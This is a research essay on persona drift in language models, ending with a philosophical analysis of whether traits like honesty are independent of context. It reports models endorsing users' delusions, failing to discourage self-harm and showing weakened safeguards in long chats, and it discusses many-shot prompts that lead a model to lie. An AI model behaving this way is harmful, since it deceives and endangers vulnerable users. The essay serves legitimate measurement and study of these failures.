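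It is also unclear how the results change with model size. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, the reversal was strongest in the Gemma model with 27 billion weights, weaker in the 12-billion model, and hard to detect in the 4-billion model. That suggests larger models adapt more, although the smallest may have been worse at following the conversation. In Gilg and colleagues' study, the probe predicted preferences better in Qwen, with 122 billion weights, than in Gemma. Yet steering changed the share of choices by only about 6 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 94 in Gemma. The researchers tried only ten pairs of tasks on Qwen. Unlike Gemma, Qwen also uses only some of its weights for each token, so steering along a single direction may work less well whatever the model's size.

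Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Lu and colleagues turned this feature off in Qwen, and their other two models didn't have it. In a model that reasons at length, the persona could fade or recover during the reasoning, before the reply begins. Gpt-oss-20b showed such a recovery when it reconsidered evil answers, but none of these studies tracked a persona through the reasoning in a long conversation.

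## Records of long working sessions and public chatbots

In most of the conversations described so far, a researcher wrote the user's messages in advance or another model played the user. Records of real use can run much longer. Programmers keep a session with an AI agent open for hours, and some chatbot users have exchanged tens of thousands of messages within a few months. Developers and users rarely assigned a persona in these conversations, so the records mainly show how well the default persona lasts.

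### Test questions after a coding session

*ContextEcho* uses 57 sessions donated by 29 people, mostly on software projects. In each session, an agent read files, ran commands and responded to the results. The main experiment used one session of 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps, where a step is one message from the user or the agent.

The researchers cut this session at 12 points, gave a model text from before the cut and asked a question unrelated to the task, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They discarded each answer so that no question could influence a later one. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

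A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 3. A reply scored 3 if it kept the default persona's cautious manner, for instance by denying any personal preferences, and 0 if it simply chose Python. The gap is the average score after filler minus the average after the session, so a positive gap means the session made a model less like its default persona.

On five questions about coding, the gap ranged from −0.15 to +1.00 across 23 models from 10 organisations and was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. The highest figure came from Kimi K2.6, which the researchers tested at only one of the 12 points. The table shows figures for some of the other models.

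| Model | Score after filler | Score after session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Opus 4.1, which the researchers call an unexplained exception among the Claude models, scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little caution left to lose. And when the researchers asked it for a single command with no introduction, its typical reply was about eight times as long after the session as after filler. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of a model that kept its manner.

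### Which answers changed

Answers to questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", hardly changed. In six of the models that shifted, the average gap was 0.09 for identity, 0.42 for preferences and 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?" Answers to factual questions, such as the capital of France, showed no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested. After hours of coding, then, a model still described itself as an AI but talked more freely about what it liked and its feelings towards the user.

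Features that software can count, such as hedging phrases and paragraph breaks, changed along with the judge's scores. But none of the 25 questions tested honesty, fairness or harm avoidance, so a model that now names a favourite programming language may be just as unwilling to deceive a customer as before.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed near the Assistant end of their axis in simulated coding conversations. Those conversations were much shorter, and the two studies also measured different things. *ContextEcho* steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end after a coding session. The model's position recovered, but its answers about its preferences became slightly less cautious. This was tried at only one layer, so the result is limited evidence that a model's position on the axis and its caution about preferences can change separately.

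### A shift that comes early

The researchers call the effect persona drift, but it was often not gradual. They tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step, and Haiku 4.5 showed a clear gap by step 5. Sonnet 4.6 showed no gap at step 5 but had one of 0.68 by step 25. Opus 4.1 stayed within 0.24 of zero throughout, as expected from its low score after filler.

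A change after one message looks more like the effect of a short prompt than of a long role-play. Most of the later measurements also gave the models about 30,000 characters of text regardless of the session's length so far, which would hide any effect of accumulating text. But when the researchers supplied all the text up to the point of measurement, the gap still changed by only 0.01 over the session (95 per cent interval −0.17 to 0.18).

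The specific history of a session also mattered little. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from an unrelated session each changed the replies about as much as the original text did. The models seem to have responded to working material in general, rather than to a character that developed during the session.

To see whether the effect held beyond the main session, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 text from all 57 sessions. The average gap was 0.165 according to the original judge, but the averages from five judge models ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and their consensus was 0.037. For this model, whether an effect appears depends largely on the judge.

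Other models differed widely on a sample of ten sessions, again with the original judge. The gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.49 for GPT-5.5, and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra. Newer models are therefore not reliably steadier than older ones.

### Summaries and a short reminder

When a coding session outgrows the context window, the tool replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the accumulated text caused the shift, compaction might remove it. Across 169 compactions, Sonnet 5's gap changed by an average of −0.03. The researchers had decided in advance that a change within 0.08 was too small to matter, so they conclude that compaction neither resets the shift nor makes it worse.

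That margin is about half of Sonnet 5's average gap, so a summary could have removed a good part of the shift without crossing it. In the main session, the researchers also waited 100 steps after each summary before measuring. Sonnet 4.6 initially needed at most 25 steps to shift, so it could have returned to its default after the summary and shifted again before the next test.

A short exchange of about 78 tokens just before the question had a much larger effect. One message reminded the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user. Another asked for a bare command and gave an example. The table shows Sonnet 5's average scores with this exchange and with several alternatives.

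| What the context contained | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Session only | 1.54 |
| Session, then an unrelated exchange of the same shape (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Session, then the 78-token exchange | 2.91 |
| Same instructions before the session and again after it | 2.99 |

One of the unrelated exchanges, a request to convert kilometres to metres, also raised the score, so any brief, orderly interruption produces part of the effect.

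The researchers describe the exchange as restoring the assistant's manner, but it also gives the model the answer that the judge rewards. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally deny having a favourite language. The exchange raised Opus 4.1 to 2.77, far above its score after filler, and produced a caution that the model did not show by default.

### Recency, volume and content

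In this case, 78 tokens overcame 30,000 characters, roughly a hundred times as much text, so the amount of text did not decide the outcome. This conflicts with a common explanation of persona drift, summarised by Leins and colleagues, that a growing conversation gradually outweighs the opening instruction.

Recency can't be the whole explanation either. The unrelated exchanges were just as recent as the reminder but had a much smaller effect. The reminder also kept Sonnet 5 near the top of the scale a hundred messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded.

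The content of the reminder mattered more than its position. With that content in the system prompt, four Claude models scored 2.50 to 2.85, compared with 0.83 to 1.67 after the session alone. They scored a further 0.15 to 0.43 points higher when the reminder came late in the conversation instead.

The reminder's effect may have lasted longer than that of the repeated persona instructions in Leins and colleagues' experiment because the reminder was an instruction to behave like an ordinary assistant rather than a character unlike the default. The reminder also stayed in the context, whereas Leins and colleagues removed each repetition after one reply.

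### Reading another model's transcript

The main session came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so for the 19 models from other companies, Claude's words appeared as their own earlier turns. Any shift in GPT-4.1 or Gemini may be imitation of Claude's style. In the larger set of sessions, Claude Code transcripts shifted Sonnet 5 about twice as much as transcripts from OpenAI's Codex did. The source of the text may matter, though the two sets could also differ in other ways.

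Borrowed transcripts may still be a reasonable substitute. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, Gemma responded to one much as it did to its own conversation, but that was a single comparison. *ContextEcho* does not establish how far each of the 23 models would shift in a session of its own.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI reported

Developers noticed changes in long conversations well before these experiments. In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with selected users, according to *The new Bing & Edge*, its series of posts to them. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* quotes Microsoft's warning that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft added that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions.

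Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company began to relax the limits five days later, according to Search Engine Land. TweakTown quotes Microsoft as admitting that its internal testing would not typically have included such long sessions.

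The limits shortened Bing's conversations, but they also gave users less time to provoke the chatbot, so we can't tell from this episode whether length alone had changed its manner. Repetition may also reflect a loss of ability.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI did not say how many messages this took or how often it happened.

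OpenAI's example suggests that a model's harm avoidance can weaken even when no one has assigned it a character. But OpenAI was describing its own product, and it published no data that would let others check the size of the effect.

OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. We cannot tell from that figure alone whether the model did worse in long conversations than in short ones. The company was still working on the problem the following year, when its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for conversations in which signs of risk emerge over time.

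### Transcripts from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The records contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a small number must have been very long.

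A model labelled the messages, and on a sample its labels agreed with the researchers' about 78 per cent of the time. According to these labels, the chatbots implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2 per cent of their messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages.

It is unclear why romantic replies and long conversations occur together. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards against romantic replies may weaken as a conversation gets longer, but romantic replies may also keep people talking. Or people who want a romantic companion may both invite such replies and stay longer.

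We also can't use the records to estimate how common these changes are. Many participants came from a support group, some had already appeared in the press, and the researchers left out records that showed no sign of delusion. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) selects cases in a similar way from WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It includes only conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. These cases show that behaviour can worsen within five turns of ordinary use, but the selection excludes the many conversations in which it did not.

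### Replaying the records with newer models

Replaying recorded conversations gives firmer evidence about length, because researchers can keep the user's latest messages the same and change how much comes before them. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the records of 18 such users. After each user message, they asked a newer model to write the next reply. They left that reply out of the context for later messages, so every model saw the same conversation.

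The replay also suggests how much selection inflated the rate of harmful behaviour in the original records. GPT-4o endorsed delusions or showed related behaviour in 50.3 per cent of its new replies, compared with 86.2 per cent of the original replies, most of which had also come from GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen excerpts in which the harmful behaviour occurred, and a second run of the same conversation often turned out better.

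They then added earlier messages from the same conversations. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 per cent without added messages to 41.1 per cent with 350. Part of this rise could come from the choice of excerpts. Only excerpts from late in a long conversation have 350 messages before them, and those may be harder cases than the excerpts tested without added messages.

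For GPT-5.4, the researchers also controlled for how often the earlier chatbot replies had shown the same kind of behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised romantic and other relationship-affirming behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. They found no clear effect on flattery or on helping users to cause harm. A single test of "harm avoidance" would therefore combine the model's active response to a user in danger, which weakened, with its willingness to help with the harm, which did not clearly change.

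However, the added messages included the user's beliefs, distress and affection as well as the chatbot's behaviour, so their effect is not due to length alone. A control with 350 messages from a calm conversation would help separate the effect of length from that of content.

### Users and products that change

In records of public chatbots, a chatbot's replies may change because the user has changed. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled the chat records of 19 people who had experienced severe delusions and found that user and chatbot amplified each other's false beliefs. The researchers could not ethically induce delusions in an experiment, so they inferred influence from the order of events. If something else, such as a worsening illness, affected the whole conversation, this method might count part of its effect as influence between user and chatbot.

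Ordinary users change less. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), people who used Bing Copilot pursued about 10 to 30 per cent fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their recorded use than in the first. In WildChat, the less active users instead tried more kinds. A difference between a person's first and hundredth conversations could therefore arise because the person is using the same model for different tasks.

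The product can also change during the record. ChatGPT's memory lets it refer to earlier conversations, so one that looks new may begin with information from months of earlier ones. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) says this makes it even harder to keep safeguards consistent. Some people in the study of delusional spirals also carried messages from one conversation to the next to preserve "their" chatbot. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced plans to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, so a change of tone halfway through a record might reflect a switch to a different model.

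Public records also lack a comparison with a short persona prompt, but an experimenter could make one by replaying a record to a model. Suppose that over 400 messages, a chatbot changed from an ordinary assistant into a devoted companion who shared the user's belief in a conspiracy. The experimenter could give a model either the full record or a two-sentence description of that companion, followed by the same new message in which the user plans to stop seeing a doctor. If the model urged the user to keep seeing the doctor after the description but not after the record, the longer context would have changed a trait, concern for the user's health, that the short persona prompt left fixed.

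## Conceptual arguments: can a trait be independent of every context?

If a model stays honest through persona prompts, hundreds of examples, a long biography and a 400-message role-play, a researcher might call its honesty "independent of context". That phrase can mean at least four things, and experiments can support some of them much better than others.

### Four claims

The most modest claim is that the model was honest in every context the researcher tried. This is easy to establish, but it only reports the results.

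A more useful claim is that the model is honest in every context up to a stated strength, such as a prompt with 100 example lies about cars. Experiments can support this if the researcher describes the set of contexts she sampled. If she draws 300 at random, tests each once and sees no lies, she can be 95 per cent confident that the model would lie in at most about 1 per cent of such tests. She can't rule out rare exceptions, and the figure doesn't cover contexts that someone else designs to make the model lie.

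A much stronger claim is that the model is honest in every possible context. A single lie would refute this, but no number of tests could prove it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different contexts of just 100 tokens. Establishing the claim would require a mathematical proof about the particular network, and nobody has proved that a large language model is honest in every context.

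Finally, a trait is permanent in a trivial sense if it belongs to the network's whole mapping from contexts to outputs. A network with fixed weights gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same context, apart from small rounding differences. Both "honest by default, dishonest after 64 lies" and "talks like a pirate when asked to" therefore describe something permanent about it.

The claim that a trait is independent of context is worth arguing about only if it specifies how strong a context the trait can withstand. That claim leaves open whether a trait that changes in stronger contexts can still belong to the network. Philosophers have discussed a similar question about the fragility of glasses and the toxicity of poisons.

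### Masking a trait and removing it

A trait is a kind of disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain conditions. On the simplest analysis, calling a glass fragile means that it would break if someone struck it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting this analysis.

Lewis imagines a sorcerer who protects one fragile glass. If anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough, so it would not break. Until then, it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis argues that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so this glass is fragile too. He calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as it was tested.

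A disposition can also remain in place without showing. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, restates his 1998 argument. Someone who swallows arsenic may survive by taking the antidote dimercaprol, but the arsenic hasn't changed and is still poisonous. The antidote interferes with the conditions the poison needs to kill. Other philosophers call this masking, and a common example is a fragile glass in bubble wrap.

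Copies of a model in different conversations have identical weights, even if one has 64 of Martin's lies in its context and another has an empty context. If dispositions depend only on the weights, both copies have the same dispositions. The lies may then have masked the model's honesty, but they can't have removed it, because that would require changing the weights, for example through further training.

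This conclusion depends on which object we are describing. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give the example of a pile of uranium that is disposed to melt down, with a fail-safe mechanism that will drop boron rods into it if radiation rises too far. The uranium alone keeps this disposition, but the uranium, rods and mechanism together do not have it. Similarly, the network may still be disposed to honesty even if the network combined with a context containing 64 lies is not. A developer who will use the same weights in a million new conversations needs to know about the network, but a buyer who has been talking to Martin all afternoon is dealing with the combination.

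How long the interference lasts may also matter. Handfield and Bird discuss a person who gets stomach aches from lemons but has just drunk milk. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the disposition survives this temporary mask. If an operation permanently changed the person's digestion, however, the disposition would be gone. By analogy, one long role-play may only mask a model's honesty. But if a company put Martin's biography and 64 of his lies at the start of every conversation, it would be misleading to call its product honest, even though the model's weights had not changed.

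The same reasoning applies to post-training, which makes lasting changes to a model's weights. On Handfield and Bird's account, a post-trained model that tells the truth by default has lost the disposition to lie by default, rather than having it masked. It may keep a different disposition, to lie after reading many lies. This counts against a popular view, described by Gilg and colleagues, that all personas are masks worn by a single underlying agent, the "Shoggoth".

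### Could masking protect any trait from refutation?

Because a model's weights are fixed, all of its default traits return in a fresh conversation. A model that prefers jazz by default will prefer jazz again in a new conversation, even after hours of praising gospel. So although the return of a default seems to support the masking reply, it is no evidence that the model's honesty is deeper than its taste in music.

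Someone who believes the model is fundamentally dishonest could use the same reply, arguing that ordinary contexts mask its dishonesty and that 64 lies reveal it. Both accounts predict the same answers in every context, so no experiment on the model's answers could show which is right.

Handfield and Bird found the same difficulty in a debate about what it means to follow a rule. When asked to add 189 and 277, Saul forgets to carry and answers 456 instead of 466. His poor memory may mask a disposition to add correctly, but it also disposes him to answer 456. Lewis allows that one thing can have two opposite dispositions. If Saul has both, we need a principled reason for treating one of them as the rule he is following. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. They think it may have an answer, but say that defenders of the dispositional approach had not yet offered one.

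One way to avoid the problem is to write the exceptions into the trait's definition. Lewis suggests defining a poison as something that kills if swallowed without its antidote. Bird considers extending this to every possible antidote and objects that nobody could list them all. The list would also make the definition less useful. If someone who has taken dimercaprol, an arsenic antidote, dies of a cobra bite, the venom was poisonous, but a definition covering only people who have taken no antidote to any poison couldn't explain the death. For language models, an open-ended list of exceptions makes the claim that a model has a trait empty, since every model is honest unless something in its context makes it dishonest.

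Defining a trait by what something would do under ideal conditions doesn't work. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, reports the objection that everything would then be disposed to do anything it possibly could. A dropped sheet of paper would break under ideal conditions for breaking, but nobody thinks the sheet is fragile.

Turyn's own proposal is easier to test. It defines a mask as something that makes a disposition less likely to show than it would be in similar cases without it. An experimenter could compare conversations that contain Martin's lies with otherwise identical conversations that have honest replies in their place. This would measure how much the lies reduce honesty. It wouldn't solve the privileging problem, because the same comparison also measures how much the honest replies reduce lying.

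A better reason to treat the default as special would be that it is much easier to restore than to displace. This would be true of honesty if it took 64 lies to make the model dishonest, but only one line announcing the end of the role-play to make it honest again. The coding-session experiments found something similar when a 78-token exchange restored a cautious manner after 30,000 characters of work, but that exchange told the model what to say about itself. A fairer test would end the role-play without mentioning honesty, and would also check how easily one line could make the model dishonest again.

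The person making the claim should also specify in advance which contexts count as masks. For example, the claim that a model is "honest unless the context contains more than 50 lies or an instruction to lie" would be false if the model lied when the context contained only ten lies and no instruction to lie.

### How many contexts are enough?

Ordinary dispositions can have exceptions. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) say an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so "in some suitable proportion" of the relevant cases (quoted in Vetter, *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*).

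Their main example is a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. If it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. The block isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly every other fall. A crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one peculiar fall. The definition also explains degrees of fragility, since one thing can break in more of the cases than another.

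On this account, a model can have a disposition to honesty even if one strange string of text makes it lie, because the string may only trigger an isolated weakness. But if the model lies in half of all ordinary role-plays about selling cars, the lies are too common to dismiss as exceptions.

Vetter points out a complication that matters for language models because they choose their words partly at random. An object might have a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. If a kind of fall counts towards its fragility only when breaking is certain, none counts, although the object is plainly fragile. Vetter proposes counting individual outcomes instead of kinds of fall. For a model, this amounts to averaging the probability of an honest answer over the contexts.

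The average depends on the mix of contexts. Suppose a model is honest 99.9 per cent of the time in ordinary conversations and 10 per cent of the time after 64 lies. If 1 per cent of the test contexts contain the lies, its average is 99 per cent. If half of them do, its average is 55 per cent. No way of weighting all possible contexts is neutral, so what counts as a "suitable proportion" depends on the purpose. Turyn cites a similar point by Fisher, that an interior designer can rightly call a television set breakable while a construction worker rightly denies it, because they have different surroundings in mind. A bank choosing a chatbot and a researcher trying to break one could also judge the same model differently while agreeing on the facts.

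### What each side gets right

One side holds that a network has a trait if the trait stays the same across ordinary contexts. We call people honest without assuming they would tell the truth under torture, and we call a glass fragile even though it would melt rather than break in a furnace. A trait that holds across ordinary contexts also lets us predict most of what a model will do. But ordinary use includes long sessions, so a test with one-paragraph personas doesn't cover all ordinary contexts.

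The other side holds that a suitable context can bring out any alternative with a non-zero probability, so a trait looks fixed only because no one has tried a strong enough context. The best support for this view is a theorem by Wolf and colleagues, but it requires a persistent ill-behaved component, which is a stronger condition than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues also prove, under a further assumption, that a protective instruction at the start of the context can give only finite protection. Generating several replies and keeping the best-behaved one doesn't guarantee good behaviour either.

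These positions conflict less than they seem to. The theorem is about whether a misleading prompt exists, but on Manley and Wasserman's account, we can credit the network with a trait as long as such prompts are uncommon. Both can be true, as with the concrete block. The practical disagreement is about how much context it takes to change a trait and whether people will supply that much in normal use. Experiments can answer both questions, at least for particular traits and models.

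### From "unmoved" to "network"

A trait that stays fixed across runs can be attributed to the network only if the runs have nothing else in common. They often also share the same question wording, chat format and judge. The format alone may favour the default persona, because post-training teaches a model to write as the Assistant after the marker that opens its turn. An experimenter could check this by having the model continue a plain story in which the persona speaks, without chat markers.

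A trait may also persist across roles because the characters share it. Nearly everyone in books and news articles wants to avoid being burned, so a network that imitated people perfectly would show this preference in almost every role. That invariance would come from what the network had learned about people, not from aims of its own. Comparing a model's prediction about a dishonest person with its choice when playing him, as proposed earlier, would help to separate these possibilities.

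### From "moved" to "character only"

If 64 lies make a model dishonest, its honesty doesn't hold in every possible context. But it may still hold in a suitable proportion of contexts, and the network may still be the reason it took 64 lies instead of four.

Suppose models A and B both lie 0.1 per cent of the time by default. After the same 64 examples in the prompt, A lies 90 per cent of the time and B lies 5 per cent. The examples explain why both rates rose, but only a difference between the networks can explain why A's rose so much further. A model's honesty therefore depends on both the character and the network, and we can't say how much comes from each, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

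The contrast between character and network is also misleading because post-training builds the default persona into the weights, so a trait can belong to the Assistant and still be a lasting feature of the network. If a many-shot experiment changes the trait, that shows only that the trait does not appear in every character the network plays.

### What might be independent of context?

Limits of ability are perhaps the most promising candidates. A persona prompt, such as a request to play a brilliant mathematician, can't add layers to a network or give it knowledge that is in neither its weights nor its context. Handfield and Bird likewise treat the inability to hold twenty-digit numbers in one's head as a permanent limit rather than a mask over a hidden ability.

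Even so, context can change some limits on what a model can do. Handfield and Bird describe a pocket calculator whose processor could add numbers of any length but whose memory and display hold only ten digits. With a larger memory, it could add larger numbers. A model's context similarly works as extra memory, so a model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step may succeed by writing out the working. A grammar and dictionary in the context might also help it translate a language that was absent from its training data. At most, the upper limit on what the model can do with every kind of help stays fixed, and a persona can still lower its performance, as when it plays a small child.

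Such ceilings also differ from traits. Handfield and Bird note that someone can be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke. Similarly, we could infer little from a context-independent limit on a model's arithmetic about whether the model is disposed to deceive.

Behaviours with zero probability would also be independent of context, but they are hard to find. The standard last step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, at least before rounding. Many programs then discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, which makes their probability zero at that step, but a different context could lift the same tokens above the cut-off. A developer can ban a word so that no context produces it, but the ban is part of the program around the network, and the model could still express the same idea in other words.

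Another candidate is the rate at which a model updates on examples, γ in the crossover formula. Two models could both eventually change their behavior, with one consistently needing more examples. The additive effects of steering and examples in the many-shot experiments suggest that examples have about the same effect from different starting points. But the rate may depend on the persona, and a line such as "The answers below are mistakes, so don't imitate them" would probably change it. It is safer to treat the rate as a property of a model for a particular trait and format.

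Mechanisms that all personas share may be more stable than any preference. Gilg and colleagues found that a preference direction fitted to the Assistant carried over partly to other personas. They also used this direction to score 500 harmful tasks and harmless versions of the same tasks, each followed by a reply they had written into Gemma's context that carried out the task. The harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher on average when Gemma was the Assistant, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher when it was an evil persona. A separate text-encoding model showed no such reversal on the same conversations, so the content of the text alone probably doesn't explain it.

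A shared direction could be a lasting feature of the network, but we couldn't use it to predict whether the model will help or harm anyone. The mechanism might also change in a longer context. The more stable these candidates are, the less they resemble the traits originally debated, such as honesty or harm avoidance.

### Reporting the strength at which a trait gives way

Researchers could report how much context it takes to change a trait instead of calling the trait fixed or changeable. Suppose an experimenter measures how often a model playing Martin hides a crash from a buyer. Each example, or shot, shows Martin lying about a different car, and she draws the shots at random from a published set. The following results are invented for illustration.

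| Shots | Log-odds of lying | Probability of lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.0 | 0.09% |
| 4 | −5.4 | 0.45% |
| 16 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| 64 | −0.6 | 35% |

These results fit the crossover formula with b = −7, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. The estimated crossover point is (7/0.8)², or about 77 shots. To test the fit, she predicts that the model will lie 89 per cent of the time after 128 shots, then measures how often it does. She also finds that a one-line persona prompt raises the starting log-odds to −5. With that prompt alone, the model still lies less than 1 per cent of the time, but its crossover point falls to about 39 shots.

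Her report might read: "The model hides a crash 0.09 per cent of the time by default. It hides one more than half the time after about 77 lies about other cars, or 39 with a one-line persona prompt." Anyone can check this claim, and it describes both the apparent stability under a short prompt and the change under a long one.

The crossover point, where the probability of lying passes 50 per cent, shouldn't be the only threshold reported. In this example, the probability passes 1 per cent after only nine shots, which may matter more to a company with a million customers. The report should also give the uncertainty in each threshold, the result after the same number of honest exchanges, and the amount of text needed to restore the default. A threshold for a second trait, such as the model's taste in music, would show whether its honesty is unusually hard to change.

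A context's strength needs a measure that doesn't depend on how the trait responds. If the experimenter defined strength as the change a context caused in the log-odds of lying, every trait that started at −7 would reach even odds at a strength of exactly 7, and the threshold would only restate the starting point. Counting examples from a fixed set avoids this circularity. For a biography or a scene, the experimenter could use human readers' estimates of how likely the character is to lie.

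A threshold for randomly drawn shots also doesn't apply to text designed to mislead the model, which might succeed with far less text. Researchers could report both the typical threshold and the lowest one found.

Some traits won't reach a threshold. If the log-odds of lying rise from −12 to −9 over 256 shots, the experimenter can report the rise and estimate how many shots it would take for the model to start lying. If the log-odds stay at −12 while the same contexts change other traits, she can report that the model's honesty held steady for up to 256 shots, which is the closest thing to context independence that this kind of experiment can detect.
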